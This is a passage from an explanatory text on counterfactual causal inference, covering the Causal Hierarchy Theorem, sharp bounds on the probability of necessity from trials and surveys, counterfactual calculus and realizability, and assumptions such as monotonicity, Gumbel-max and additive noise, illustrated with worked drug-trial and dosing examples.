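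A coupling pairs Y_0 and Y_1 in a joint distribution whose separate distributions the trial has already fixed. Ibeling and Icard, in *Comparing Causal Frameworks*, define counterfactual probabilities through a joint distribution over all the potential outcomes. Summing it over the outcomes that an experiment does not involve gives the result of that experiment. The summation loses the information about how outcomes are related within one patient, and many different joint distributions give the same totals.

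In Alice's trial, one number specifies the coupling, but outcomes on a continuous scale allow far more couplings. De Lara gives three for the dose trial, in which a patient took a dose of 4 and scored 5. Scores at each dose follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on about 7.8 at dose 4 and 9.7 at dose 6. This patient scored about 2.8 points below the average for dose 4. The counterfactual question is what the same patient would have scored at dose 6.

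- If each patient stays the same distance above or below average at every dose, the score would have been about 6.9.
- If a patient who is below average at doses under 5 is above average by the same amount at higher doses, it would have been about 12.6.
- If a patient's deviations at different doses are related, but less closely the further apart the doses are, the model gives a range of scores. With De Lara's settings it centres on about 8.0.

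All three models have the same bell curve at every dose, so the trial can't distinguish between them. De Lara also warns that adjusting the numbers in an equation is a poor way to explore the alternatives. Multiplying the average response in the first model by a constant changes the predicted trial results, but each patient still stays the same distance from the average.

### The Causal Hierarchy Theorem

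Bareinboim and colleagues proved that these examples are typical, in a result they call the Causal Hierarchy Theorem. It applies to models without loops that have finitely many modelled variables, each with finitely many values. It allows hidden factors to affect several variables at once.

For a given model, the third rung collapses into the second if every other model with the same observational and interventional probabilities also has the same counterfactual probabilities. Experiments would then be enough to answer any counterfactual question about the modelled variables. According to the theorem, the models for which any rung collapses into a lower one form a set of measure zero.

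Measure here is a kind of volume. Bareinboim and colleagues treat models with identical counterfactual probabilities as the same model, and represent each by the list of those probabilities, which is a point in a finite-dimensional space. A set of measure zero has no volume, though it may contain infinitely many points, like a line across a square. The probability of drawing a model with a collapse at random from any smooth distribution is therefore zero.

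For a drug trial like Alice's, the exceptions are the trials in which the treated or untreated recovery rate is exactly 0% or 100%. In those trials, the two rates determine the shares of the response types. In any other trial, the shares could be different without changing either rate. If we plot each possible trial as a point in a square, with the untreated recovery rate along one side and the treated rate along the other, the exceptions lie on the edges, which have no area.

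The general proof also works by making a small change to a model. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, illustrate it with a population in which half the people recover with or without treatment and half never recover. The change affects two small groups, one from each half, each making up a share ε of the population. One group now recovers only if treated, and the other only if untreated. The recovery rate is still 50% with or without treatment, but the share of people who benefit from treatment has risen from 0 to ε.

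With more variables, the change also has to preserve the result of every experiment on every combination of them. Bareinboim and colleagues pick two settings of the background factors that give some potential outcome different values, and swap those values with a small probability. In their invented hospital, doing this for 1% of the population adds half a percentage point to the share of patients who would survive both if someone induced hypertension and if someone prevented it, while the hospital records and the results of all possible experiments stay the same. The swap is possible whenever there is some chance variation. Models without it have to satisfy exact equalities, such as a recovery rate of precisely zero, which confine them to a set with no volume.

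Bareinboim and colleagues also give an example of a model that does collapse. Let U be a fair coin, X = U and Y = X. Setting X to 1 then always produces Y = 1, and setting it to 0 always produces Y = 0. If this were a drug trial, every treated patient would recover and no untreated patient would. All the cards in each stack would be identical, so any way of pairing them would show that every patient would recover if treated and not otherwise.

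Ibeling and Icard show that an experimenter cannot verify that a system is one of these exceptions. They count a hypothesis as verifiable if some test almost certainly accepts it in the long run when it is true, and keeps the risk of wrongly accepting it below a fixed limit at every sample size. No hypothesis that would let people infer all counterfactuals from experiments meets this standard, even if they can run every conceivable experiment. For example, no number of untreated patients who fail to recover can establish that the recovery rate is exactly zero. The true rate might be one in ten million, and experiments would then no longer determine the exact answer.

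### Limits of the theorem

In practice, a narrow range of possible answers may be good enough. Suppose that 99% of treated patients recover and 1% of untreated patients do. Then at most 1 in 99 of the treated patients who recovered would have recovered without treatment, which is precise enough for most purposes. In Pearl's 50/50 trial, the probability that a treated patient who died would have survived without treatment could be anything from 0 to 1. The theorem does not distinguish these cases, because it concerns whether experiments determine the answer exactly, not how wide the remaining range is.

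Real systems are also not drawn at random from the space of all models. Engineers design switches and logic circuits so that the output depends only on the input, which puts these systems as close to the exceptional set as engineering allows.

Experiments can still identify some quantities on the third rung, because the absence of a collapse means only that they leave at least one counterfactual probability undetermined. In Alice's trial, the effect of treatment on the treated is 30 percentage points whatever the harm rate is. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* places this quantity on the second rung, because it depends only on the two outcome distributions among the treated and not on how they are coupled. The theorem also assumes very little about the system. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as a general impossibility result, since researchers can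 often add assumptions, such as a causal graph, that make an inference valid.

Alice's question is one of the harder ones. Ibeling and Icard examined six quantities that relate a cause to an outcome in this way, including the probability of necessity. Experiments determine none of them except in a negligible set of cases, even when the variables' order in time is known.

### Three meanings of "by convention"

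One might conclude that Alice's answer is fixed by convention. This could mean any of three things:

- The data are compatible with more than one answer.
- The modeller's choice of equation determines which answer comes out.
- There is no fact about Alice that could make one choice right and another wrong.

The theorem and the table for Alice's trial both support the claim about data. In the table, the same two recovery rates are consistent with answers from 14% to 57%.

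The claim about the modeller's choice describes what happens in practice. An analyst who adopts the severity equation gets 57%, and may have adopted it only because it was easy to compute with. De Lara calls the choice of a coupling "arbitrary and unfalsifiable" and wants analysts to state it separately from the parts of the model that experiments can test. But there may still be good reasons for a choice that a trial can't test. A pharmacologist who knows how the drug works may have good grounds for thinking that it prevents nobody's recovery, which would favour the "no harm" column.

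The claim that there is no fact does not follow from the other two. A blog post, *Causal graphs and counterfactuals*, points out that someone could build a device to follow one mixture of response functions or another, even though the mixtures give the same probabilities. Suppose an engineer builds two sealed boxes, each with a switch, a lamp and a mechanism that flips a hidden coin before every use. One box follows Pearl's no-effect equation and the other follows the reversal equation. Nobody could tell them apart by working the switch and watching the lamp. Yet there is a fact about what the lamp would have done had the switch been in the other position, and anyone who opened the box could find it out.

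Researchers disagree about whether patients are like these boxes. According to Beckers, Pearl assumes that one of the canonical models is true, and that we are uncertain about a counterfactual only because we don't know which one. The statistician Philip Dawid denies that response types always correspond to something real, and considers counterfactuals meaningless where they do not. Beckers agrees with Dawid that response types often represent nothing real, but argues that counterfactuals can have well-defined probabilities even then. All three positions are compatible with the theorem and with every result of Alice's trial.

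## How far data and a causal graph narrow the answer

Alice's chance of recovering without the drug ranges from 14% to 57% across the models that fit her trial. Other kinds of data can narrow that range before anyone chooses an equation.

### The range from the trial alone

Let b again be the share of patients who recover only if treated. A coin flip decided who got the drug, so b is also their share among the treated patients. Since 70% of the treated patients recovered, Alice's probability of necessity is b/0.7.

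The two recovery rates are consistent with any value of b from 0.3 to 0.6, so her probability of necessity lies between 3/7 and 6/7, or about 43% and 86%.

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper first published in 2000, give the general formula for a treatment that chance assigns. With PN for the probability of necessity, it is

max[0, P(Y_1 = 1) − P(Y_0 = 1)] / P(Y_1 = 1) ≤ PN ≤ min[P(Y_1 = 1), P(Y_0 = 0)] / P(Y_1 = 1)

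These bounds are sharp, meaning that for each bound, some model that fits the data reaches it. For Alice, the "no harm" model reaches 43% and the "most harm" model reaches 86%. If the treatment raises recovery on average, the lower bound equals 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the treated recovery rate divided by the untreated one. The lower bound exceeds 50% when treatment more than doubles the recovery rate, but in Alice's trial RR is only 1.75.

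The same formula applies within any subgroup, so measuring more about patients can narrow the range. Suppose that half of them carry a genetic marker. Carriers recover 80% of the time without the drug and always with it, while non-carriers never recover without it and recover 40% of the time with it. The overall rates are still 40% and 70%. But now exactly 20% of carriers and 40% of non-carriers recover only if treated, so b is 0.3 and the range for a patient like Alice shrinks to a single value, 43%. If we also know Alice's marker status, the answer is 20% if she is a carrier and 100% if she is not. Recovery rates in real subgroups are rarely exactly 0% or 100%, so a real marker would usually narrow the range but not to a single value.

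### What people's own choices reveal

Mueller and Pearl (2021), in *Personalized Decision Making*, a post on Pearl's blog, imagine a trial in which 10% of patients die with a drug and 10% die without it. Two of the models that fit this result are:

- Model 1: the drug has no effect on anyone.
- Model 2: the drug saves 10% of patients and kills another 10%.

Suppose that a survey of the same population, in which people choose whether to take the drug, finds that everybody survives. This rules out Model 1, under which a tenth of the population would die whatever they chose. People must have been avoiding a danger that the trial exposed them to. Mueller and Pearl call this survey result extreme and unlikely, but the argument also works if survival in the survey is only somewhat higher or lower than in the trial.

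A different survey could rule out Model 2 instead. Suppose everyone who chose the drug died and everyone who avoided it survived. Anyone the drug saves would survive with it and die without it, but no taker survived and no avoider died. The drug therefore saves nobody. Since its average effect is zero, it kills nobody either, and the takers must be the 10% who would have died in any case.

Choices carry this information because they often depend on things that also affect the outcome. A patient who has reacted badly to similar drugs may refuse this one, or a doctor may notice a warning sign that no researcher recorded. Such confounding usually makes it hard to compare people who take the drug with people who don't, but it helps here because a trial on the same population shows what would happen without confounding.

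Tian and Pearl derived the limits on b for any combination of the two studies. In the table below, Y_0 and Y_1 are outcomes estimated from the trial, and X and Y are treatments and outcomes in the survey.

| Limit on b, the share who recover only if treated | Reason |
|---|---|
| At least 0 | A share cannot be negative. |
| At least P(Y_1 = 1) − P(Y_0 = 1) | Treating everyone instead of no one adds this many recoveries, and only patients who benefit can supply them. |
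| At least P(Y = 1) − P(Y_0 = 1) | Letting people choose, instead of treating no one, adds this many. |
| At least P(Y_1 = 1) − P(Y = 1) | Treating everyone, instead of letting people choose, adds this many. |
| At most P(Y_1 = 1) | Patients who benefit recover if treated. |
| At most P(Y_0 = 0) | They do not recover if untreated. |
| At most P(X = 1, Y = 1) + P(X = 0, Y = 0) | In the survey, they either took the drug and recovered or went without it and did not. |
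| At most P(Y_1 = 1) − P(Y_0 = 1) + P(X = 1, Y = 0) + P(X = 0, Y = 1) | b is the average effect plus the harm rate, and harmed patients either took the drug and did not recover or went without it and did. |

Mueller and Pearl apply these limits to an invented drug. Its trials show no difference between the sexes: 49% of men and women survive with the drug and 21% without it. In a survey, 70% of each sex choose the drug. The survival rate is 70% for men who take it, men who avoid it and women who avoid it, but 27% for women who take it. For men, b is then at least 0.70 − 0.21 = 0.49 and at most 0.49, so the drug saves 49% of men and kills 21%. For women, both limits are 0.28, so the drug saves 28% and kills none.

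Those numbers are convenient, because the men's figures hold only if every man the drug would save takes it and every man it would kill avoids it. If the men chose less perfectly, the data would leave a range of possible answers.

A survey could also narrow the range from Alice's trial. Suppose that half of similar patients take the drug in ordinary practice, and that 90% of those who take it and 80% of those who don't recover. Overall recovery is then 85%, so b is at least 0.85 − 0.40 = 0.45. It is at most 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.55, the share of patients who either took the drug and recovered or went without it and did not recover. Alice's probability of necessity now lies between 64% and 79%. This rules out the severity equation, which gave 43%, and shows that the drug prevents recovery in at least 15% of patients.

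### When the person chose the treatment

Alice got her drug from a coin flip. For someone who chose a treatment, the choice itself is part of the evidence, and Tian and Pearl give these bounds:

[P(Y = 1) − P(Y_0 = 1)] / P(X = 1, Y = 1) ≤ PN ≤ [P(Y_0 = 0) − P(X = 0, Y = 0)] / P(X = 1, Y = 1)

A lower bound below 0 counts as 0, and an upper bound above 1 counts as 1. Both bounds divide by the share of people who, like the person in question, chose the treatment and had the outcome. The lower bound's numerator is the net share of outcomes that would disappear if nobody took the treatment. These must all come from people who chose it and had the outcome only because of it. The upper bound's numerator is the share of people who would escape the outcome untreated, minus the share who went untreated and escaped it. This leaves the people who took the treatment but would have escaped the outcome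 without it, and at most all of them had the outcome. The calculation uses survey data and only the untreated half of a trial.

Tian and Pearl illustrate the formula with an invented lawsuit over Mr. A, who chose to take a drug and died. In a trial, 16 in 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 in 1,000 die without it. In ordinary practice, where half the patients take the drug, 2 in 1,000 takers die and 28 in 1,000 non-takers die. The non-takers who die make up 14 in 1,000 of all patients, which equals the death rate if nobody took the drug. So none of the takers would have died without it, and the probability that Mr. A would have lived without it is 100%. The trial's figures alone would have suggested a probability of (16 − 14)/16, or 12.5%.

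This certainty is fragile because the formula divides by 0.001, the proportion of patients who both took the drug and died, which magnifies any error a thousandfold. If the trial's untreated death rate were 14.5 per 1,000 instead of 14, the lower bound would fall from 100% to 50%.

### When two studies fit together

Combining a trial with a survey requires that both draw on the same population. A trial that excludes frail patients, for instance, may have a different mix of response types from the survey. Each person must also respond to the treatment in the same way whether they chose it or a researcher assigned it. Mueller and Pearl describe the required response as "purely biological". If believing in a drug helps people recover, and those who choose it believe in it more, the model has to include that belief.

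Data can expose some violations of the assumptions. The share of people in a survey who both take the drug and recover cannot exceed the share who would recover if everyone took it. If the first figure were 80% in the survey and the second were 70% in the trial, then, sampling error aside, at least one of the assumptions would be false. Tian and Pearl give a full set of such checks, but two mismatched studies can still pass them by chance.

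### Searching over response types

Tian and Pearl obtained their formulas with a general method. Balke and Pearl (2013) explain it in *Counterfactual Probabilities*, which dates from 1994, using an example about a party. Bob attends 90% of the parties that Ann attends and 10% of those she misses. Both are absent tonight, and the question is whether Bob would have come if Ann had.

The method treats the shares of Bob's response types as unknowns. He might come to every party, to none, only if Ann comes, or only if she stays away. Each known rate is a sum of these shares:

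P(always) + P(only with Ann) = 0.9

P(always) + P(only without Ann) = 0.1

The four shares also add up to 1, and none is negative. Bob and Ann were both absent, so his type is either "only with Ann" or "never". These two types make up 90% of the total, so the answer is P(only with Ann)/0.9, assuming that Ann's attendance is unrelated to Bob's type. The share of "always" can be anything from 0 to 0.1, which puts "only with Ann" between 0.8 and 0.9 and the answer between 89% and 100%.

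Balke and Pearl describe mechanisms that give different answers within this range. If illness or work sometimes keeps Bob away regardless of Ann, the answer is 90%. If he misses her parties only when he is angry and does the opposite of what she does, the answer is 100%, because he would have come tonight if he were angry. A modeller who believes Bob is never spiteful can add another equation that sets "only without Ann" to zero, which gives an answer of 89%.

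Finding the largest or smallest value of a sum subject to these equations and inequalities is a linear programme, a standard problem that computers solve exactly. For a trial combined with a survey, the unknowns are the eight combinations of response type and chosen treatment. Balke's program, which solves such problems with symbols in place of numbers, produced the limits in the table above. If patients in a trial sometimes ignore their assignment, there are sixteen unknowns, one for each combination of four compliance types and four response types. In other models the quantity of interest is not a simple sum, and the search is harder. Balke and Pearl warn that it may stop at a local optimum, which would make the reported range too narrow.

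For a long time, there were no simple formulas for sharp bounds on the probabilities of causation when a treatment had more than two options. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) proposed bounds for any number of treatments and outcomes, and Shu and Li (2026) proved these bounds sharp in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*. An analyst with trial and survey data on five doses, for example, can now compute the bounds directly.

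### What a causal graph adds

A graph with more variables brings further assumptions, since each missing arrow denies that one variable directly affects another. Correa and Bareinboim (2024), in *Counterfactual Graphical Models*, turn these assumptions into a counterfactual calculus. It extends Pearl's do-calculus, a set of rules for deriving the effects of interventions, and has three rules of its own:

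- **Consistency.** Y_x can replace Y, and the other way round, for people who in fact have X = x.
- **Exclusion.** An intervention can be dropped if it has no remaining route to the outcome. If X affects Y only through Z, then once Z is fixed, setting X as well makes no difference.
- **Independence.** Variables from different worlds are independent if the graph shows no open connection between them. To check this, one draws the actual and imagined worlds side by side, joined by the background factors that they share.

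Correa and Bareinboim proved that these rules are complete. If the rules and the ordinary laws of probability cannot reduce a counterfactual to the available observational and experimental probabilities, the graph and those data do not determine it.

The calculus can give a single answer to some questions about direct effects. *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects* (Robins and Richardson, 2010) uses the example of a randomised trial of giving up smoking. Let X = 1 for people who keep smoking and 0 for those who quit, let Z be high blood pressure a month later, and let Y be a heart attack within three months. Smoking may cause heart attacks by raising blood pressure and also in other ways. To isolate the other ways, we ask what proportion of people would have a heart attack if they smoked but their blood pressure stayed as it would have been had they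 quit. This is P(Y_{1,Z_0} = 1), where Z_0 is blood pressure after quitting. Subtracting the heart attack rate among quitters gives the natural direct effect, which Robins and Richardson call the pure direct effect.

The derivation first splits people by their value of Z_0:

P(Y_{1,Z_0} = 1) = Σ_z P(Y_{1,z} = 1, Z_0 = z)

If the background factors for blood pressure and heart attacks are independent, each joint probability becomes a product:

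P(Y_{1,Z_0} = 1) = Σ_z P(Y_{1,z} = 1) × P(Z_0 = z)

The trial can supply both factors. Suppose 20% of quitters have high blood pressure, and smokers' heart attack rates are 10% with high blood pressure and 4% without. The sum is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 5.2%. If 2% of quitters have heart attacks, the direct effect is 5.2 − 2 = 3.2 percentage points.

Hidden common causes can block this derivation, but data from a suitable experiment can sometimes make the answer derivable. *Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments* (2021) gives a general method for deciding which combinations of data are enough.

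None of this gives Alice a single answer. Independent background factors can separate a person's blood pressure from their heart attack risk, but Y_0 and Y_1 in her trial come from the same equation and share a background factor, so the graph doesn't restrict how they are related.

### Independence across worlds

Turning the joint probability into a product required assuming that Y_{1,z} and Z_0 are independent, meaning that whether people would have a heart attack as smokers with a given blood pressure is unrelated to whether they would have high blood pressure as non-smokers. Robins and Richardson object that no experiment on smoking, blood pressure and heart attacks can check this assumption, because nobody can be both a smoker and a non-smoker over the same months.

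Robins and Richardson compare Pearl's model with weaker models that assume only what is needed to predict experiments. In Pearl's model, the independence needed to calculate the direct effect follows from independent background factors. Both kinds of model predict the same results for every experiment on the variables in the graph. Robins and Richardson construct a case where all those predictions are correct but Pearl's figure for the direct effect is wrong, so no experiment on those variables could reveal the error.

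Without the cross-world assumption, the data still give bounds. In the smoking example, the people who would have a heart attack as smokers with high blood pressure might all be people who would have high blood pressure even after quitting, or none of them might be. The 5.2% then becomes a range from 0% to 14%, and the direct effect could be anything from −2 to 12 percentage points. The range can be much narrower with other data. For example, it would be 3% to 5% if only 1% of quitters had high blood pressure.

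Pearl replied by describing an experiment that would measure the direct effect. Suppose that nicotine harms the heart only by raising blood pressure, and that nothing else in the smoke affects blood pressure. People who switched to nicotine-free cigarettes would then have the blood pressure of quitters and the other risks of smokers, so a trial of such cigarettes would estimate P(Y_{1,Z_0} = 1) directly. Robins and Richardson show that this reply relies on a larger graph, in which nicotine and the rest of the smoke are separate variables. With that graph, even the weaker models give a single answer. But if one substance both raised blood pressure and damaged the heart directly, no cigarette could produce one of these effects without the other.

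Robins and Richardson do not conclude that untestable assumptions are always unscientific. Many experiments that are possible in principle would be unethical or impractical, and even a real experiment relies on the assumption that the intervention changes only what it is meant to change. They recommend looking for an experiment that would correspond to a direct effect, because the search shows whether one is plausible.

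### Recording a choice before overriding it

An ordinary trial replaces each patient's own choice with a coin flip. The staff could first ask each patient which treatment they would choose, record the answer, and then flip the coin. Raghavan and Bareinboim call this counterfactual randomisation in *Counterfactual Realizability* (2025), building on a procedure that Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl introduced in 2015. It yields samples from P(Y_0, X), where X is the patient's natural choice. Like the effect of treatment on the treated, this distribution is on the third rung.

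In the survey imagined for Alice's drug, 40% of all patients were avoiders who recovered, the same as the recovery rate if nobody took the drug. So nobody who would choose the drug would recover without it. If Alice had told the staff that she wanted the drug, her probability of necessity would be 100%. If she had said that she would avoid it, the probability would be between 0% and 40%. These figures are valid only if patients report truthfully what they would have done and being asked doesn't change their response to treatment.

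Raghavan and Bareinboim call a distribution realizable if an experimenter can draw samples from it. Their basic constraint is that each unit can go through each causal mechanism only once, since a patient who gets the other treatment later may have changed. They proved that even an experimenter who can perform every form of counterfactual randomisation can sample a distribution only if it never requires the same variable under two different conditions, either as an outcome or as a step on the way to one. P(Y_0, X) meets this test, but P(Y_0, Y_1) and P(Y_0, X, Y), the distribution needed for Alice's question, always fail it.

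However, different variables can respond to different values of the same treatment. Raghavan and Bareinboim imagine an AI system that issues speeding tickets from camera footage and may be biased against certain car colours. Colour might also affect speed, because other drivers react to a red car. After a blue car has passed, an auditor can edit the video to make it red without changing its speed. The auditor can then measure the direct effect of colour without assuming independence across worlds. As with nicotine-free cigarettes, the method adds a variable, here the pixels, that carries the cause's influence to only one of its effects. It works only if the pixels convey everything about colour that the system uses.

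Defining a counterfactual therefore does not make it available to an experimenter. In *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, Park and Lee (2026) make this point about automated decisions, and they consider only the options that a stated set of experimental abilities supports.

### Where testing stops

The same drawing of a causal graph can stand for stronger or weaker claims. Yang and Bareinboim, in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, published in 2025, rank five ways of reading it. In their example, a person's diet affects body mass index (BMI) and cholesterol, and the graph has no other arrows or hidden common causes. Each reading in the table keeps the claims above it and adds one:

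| Reading of the graph | Example of what it claims | What could refute the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | Among people on the same diet, BMI and cholesterol are independent. | Observation |
| Causal Bayesian network | Assigning a diet gives the same cholesterol levels as observing people who chose it. | A randomised trial |
| Layer 2.25 network | The diet people would choose is independent of their BMI and cholesterol on an assigned diet. | Recording the choice, then randomising |
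| Layer 2.5 network | BMI on one diet is independent of cholesterol on another. | Randomising the diet separately for each outcome |
| Counterfactual Bayesian network | A person's two possible BMIs, taken together, are independent of their two possible cholesterol levels. | No experiment can test the whole claim |

A graph higher in this ranking lets us answer more questions and is harder to refute. The claim that Robins and Richardson criticised belongs with the layer 2.5 network, because it concerns different variables under different treatments. An experimenter could in principle test it by sending a separate treatment to each variable, as in the camera example, but nobody knows how to do that with a real diet.

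Recording choices adds less information about the population when there are only two treatments, because a trial and a survey already determine P(Y_0, X) by the same subtraction that gave the survival rate of treated patients in the invented hospital. With three or more treatments the subtraction no longer works, and *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2026) shows that recording choices can then tighten the bounds on quantities such as the probability of necessity.

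They also proved that experiments and a graph cannot generally reduce those bounds to a single value. If a counterfactual distribution could not be sampled even with every form of counterfactual randomisation, no graph makes it computable from the distributions that experimenters can sample without further restrictions on the functional form or the probabilities. The upper and lower bounds can still coincide for exceptional data, such as those in Mr. A's case. In Alice's trial they differ, so getting a single answer requires an assumption about the equation. For example, assuming monotonicity, which here means that the drug prevents nobody's recovery, would give an answer of 43%.

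## Choosing a functional form and seeing what it assumes

The assumption that gives Alice's question a single answer usually comes from the choice of functional form. Every common form implies something about individual patients, and once that implication is stated plainly, a doctor or a judge can consider whether it is believable.

### Monotonicity for yes-or-no outcomes

Under monotonicity, the drug prevents nobody's recovery, as in the severity equation. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, write the general version as

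Y = 1 if U ≤ g(x, t), otherwise 0

Here U is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and g(x, t) is the recovery rate of patients with characteristics x under treatment t. The table compares this equation with the other two models of Alice's trial. U and V are independent background factors.

| | Monotonicity | Independent outcomes | Most opposed outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated patients recover if | U < 0.7 | U < 0.7 | U < 0.7 |
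| Untreated patients recover if | U < 0.4 | V < 0.4 | U ≥ 0.6 |
| Correlation between Y_0 and Y_1 | 0.53 | 0 | −0.80 |
| Alice's probability of necessity | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Chance that a treated patient who did not recover would have recovered untreated | 0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Chance that an untreated patient who did not recover would have recovered on the drug | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1 |

The correlation row shows that one number is enough to choose among the possible models of this trial. If r is the correlation between a patient's two outcomes, Alice's probability of necessity is 0.60 − 0.32r. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* reports that a positive correlation is often a reasonable assumption, and it is weaker than monotonicity. Assuming a positive correlation would put Alice's probability between 43% and 60%, about two fifths of the range that the trial allows. Independence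 (r = 0), which gives 60%, would be natural if recovery depended on chance separately under each treatment.

Monotonicity is most plausible when a treatment affects the outcome in only one way. It fails when a drug cures some people but has side effects that stop others from recovering, and a positive average effect can hide this. Suppose Alice's trial contained two equally large groups. In one, the drug raises recovery from 10% to 100%, and in the other it lowers it from 70% to 40%. The overall recovery rates are still 40% without the drug and 70% with it, but the drug must have prevented recovery in at least 30% of the second group. If the threshold equation includes group membership, the probability of necessity is 90% if Alice is in the first group and 0% if she is in the second.

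Subgroup averages don't always give such a warning. The same paper describes two groups in which treatment raises survival from 40% to 60%. In one group, 20% of people benefit and nobody is harmed. In the other, 50% benefit and 30% are harmed.

With more than two possible outcomes, knowing that the drug harms nobody is no longer enough to determine a single answer. Suppose patients end up in poor, fair or good health. Without the drug, half are in poor health and half in fair health. With it, half are in fair health and half in good health. The drug might move everyone up one level. Or it might move everyone who would have been in poor health straight to good health and leave the rest unchanged. Nobody is worse off in either case, but a treated patient in fair health would have been in poor health without the drug in the first case and in fair health in the second.

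### The Gumbel-max rule for several categories

Threshold equations can handle several categories if the analyst stacks the categories along the scale of U in some order. When the categories have no natural order, the choice of order affects the answer. Oberst and Sontag give an example with four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the actual treatment | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
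| Probability under the alternative | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Alternative divided by actual | 0 | 1 | 0.83 | 2.5 |

Suppose a patient had outcome 2. If the analyst stacks the outcomes in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the patient's U is between 0.25 and 0.5, and values in that range give outcome 3 under the alternative treatment. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, the same range gives outcome 4. Both orders reproduce all eight probabilities.

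The first answer is odd, because the alternative treatment makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before. Oberst and Sontag rule out such answers with a condition they call counterfactual stability. Under this condition, a patient who had outcome i can switch to outcome j only if the change of treatment multiplies the probability of j by a larger factor than that of i. Here the patient could only have stayed at outcome 2 or moved to outcome 4.

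Their Gumbel-max equation satisfies this condition. Each outcome j gets a score, and the highest score wins:

Y = the outcome j with the largest value of log P(Y = j | x) + g_j

The background factors g_j are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, each computed as −log(−log u) from a number u drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With these draws, each outcome is selected with exactly the right probability. To answer a counterfactual question, a program draws many sets of g_j, keeps those that select the observed outcome, and recomputes the selection with the probabilities for the other treatment. In the example, the patient would have had about a 77% chance of staying at outcome 2 and about a 23% chance of moving to outcome 4.

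With only two outcomes, stability implies monotonicity, so the Gumbel-max rule also gives 43% for Alice. Under the rule, a treatment has no effect on anyone's outcome if it leaves every probability unchanged. In Pearl's trial where half the patients die in either arm, the rule therefore yields the no-effect model rather than the reversal model. This makes the rule unsuitable if you suspect that a drug saves some patients and kills as many others.

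The 77% does not follow from stability alone. A rule that changes as few patients' outcomes as possible would leave everyone with outcome 2 at outcome 2, and it is also stable for these two treatments. In 2019 Oberst and Sontag knew of no other mechanism that is stable and can reproduce any set of probabilities, but they had not proved that none exists.

They tried the rule on a simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They learned a treatment policy from 1,000 simulated patients whose glucose levels and diabetes status were hidden. Standard methods rated this policy above the one used to treat the patients, but it was much worse. According to the Gumbel-max model, 10% of the patients had died but would probably have lived under the new policy. One of these patients' records showed that the policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously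 low. The hidden variables had caused the mistake, and the individual predictions helped reviewers find it by narrowing down which records to read.

### Additive noise and rank preservation

For an outcome on a continuous scale, the most common choice is additive noise. The equation adds the background factor to the average response. In De Lara's dose trial it is

Y = m(T) + U, with m(t) = 10 sin(πt/14)

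where T is the dose and U follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average score is m(4) = 7.82 at dose 4 and m(6) = 9.75 at dose 6. The patient who scored 5 at dose 4 has U = 5 − 7.82 = −2.82, so at dose 6 the score would have been 9.75 − 2.82 = 6.93. Under this equation, everybody gains exactly 1.93 points from the higher dose.

The reversed equation is Y = m(T) + sign(5 − T) × U, where the sign is +1 for doses below 5 and −1 for doses above 5. The patient's U is still −2.82, but at dose 6 the sign is −1, so U now raises Y to 9.75 + 2.82 = 12.57.

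De Lara's third model draws a curve for each patient, with one score for every dose, from a Gaussian process, so the scores at any set of doses have a joint normal distribution. The correlation between a patient's scores at doses t and t′ is exp(−(t − t′)²/8), which for doses 4 and 6 is exp(−0.5), or about 0.61. Only that fraction of the patient's shortfall at dose 4 carries over to dose 6, so the expected score at dose 6 is 9.75 − 0.61 × 2.82 = 8.04, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.61²), or about 0.80.

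| Model | This patient's score at dose 6 | Share of all patients who would do worse at dose 6 than at dose 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Additive noise | 6.9 | 0% |
| Gaussian process | 8.0, give or take 0.8 | about 1.5% |
| Reversed sign | 12.6 | about 17% |

A doctor might have grounds to reject the reversed equation. Under it, the patient would have scored about 6.1 at a dose of 4.9 and 11.9 at a dose of 5.1. Few drugs would cause such a jump in one person while the average response rises smoothly.

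Additive noise is a special case of rank preservation, the assumption that patients keep their position in the outcome distribution whatever treatment they get. The patient in the example is in the lowest 0.25% at dose 4, so under rank preservation the patient is also in the lowest 0.25% at dose 6, where the score is again 6.9. In general, an analyst finds the percentile of the observed outcome under the actual treatment, then takes the outcome at that percentile under the other treatment.

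Rank preservation allows some patients to gain less than others, or even to get worse. If scores at dose 6 had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, a patient 2.82 standard deviations below average would score 9.75 − 5.64 ≈ 4.1, less than the actual 5, although the average patient would still improve. Rank preservation therefore differs from the monotonicity in Alice's trial, where the treatment never makes anyone worse off. Papers on continuous outcomes often use "monotonicity" to mean instead that the outcome always rises with the background factor.

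Rank preservation is plausible when one lasting trait, such as general health, dominates the outcome under every treatment. It is less plausible when different treatments suit different people. Whether ranks hold can also depend on which variables the model includes. If a drug adds 10 points to every woman's score and nothing to any man's, ranks stay the same within each sex but not across the whole group, because a woman who was 5 points behind a man overtakes him. De Lara notes that most articles on individual counterfactuals rely on rank preservation, and considers its intuitive appeal a legitimate reason to choose it, as long as analysts present it as a choice.

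### Why a good fit does not confirm the form

Data can refute the assumption that noise is additive. Under this assumption, changing the dose shifts the distribution of scores without altering its shape. De Lara proves that if scores follow a bell curve at every dose, an additive equation fits only when the spread is the same at every dose. An additive equation therefore can't fit a trial in which scores vary more at dose 6 than at dose 4.

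The reversed equation fits the same trial, so passing this test does not show that additive noise is true of individuals. Any equation that preserves ranks has a reversed version that fits equally well, unless noise has no effect on the outcome.

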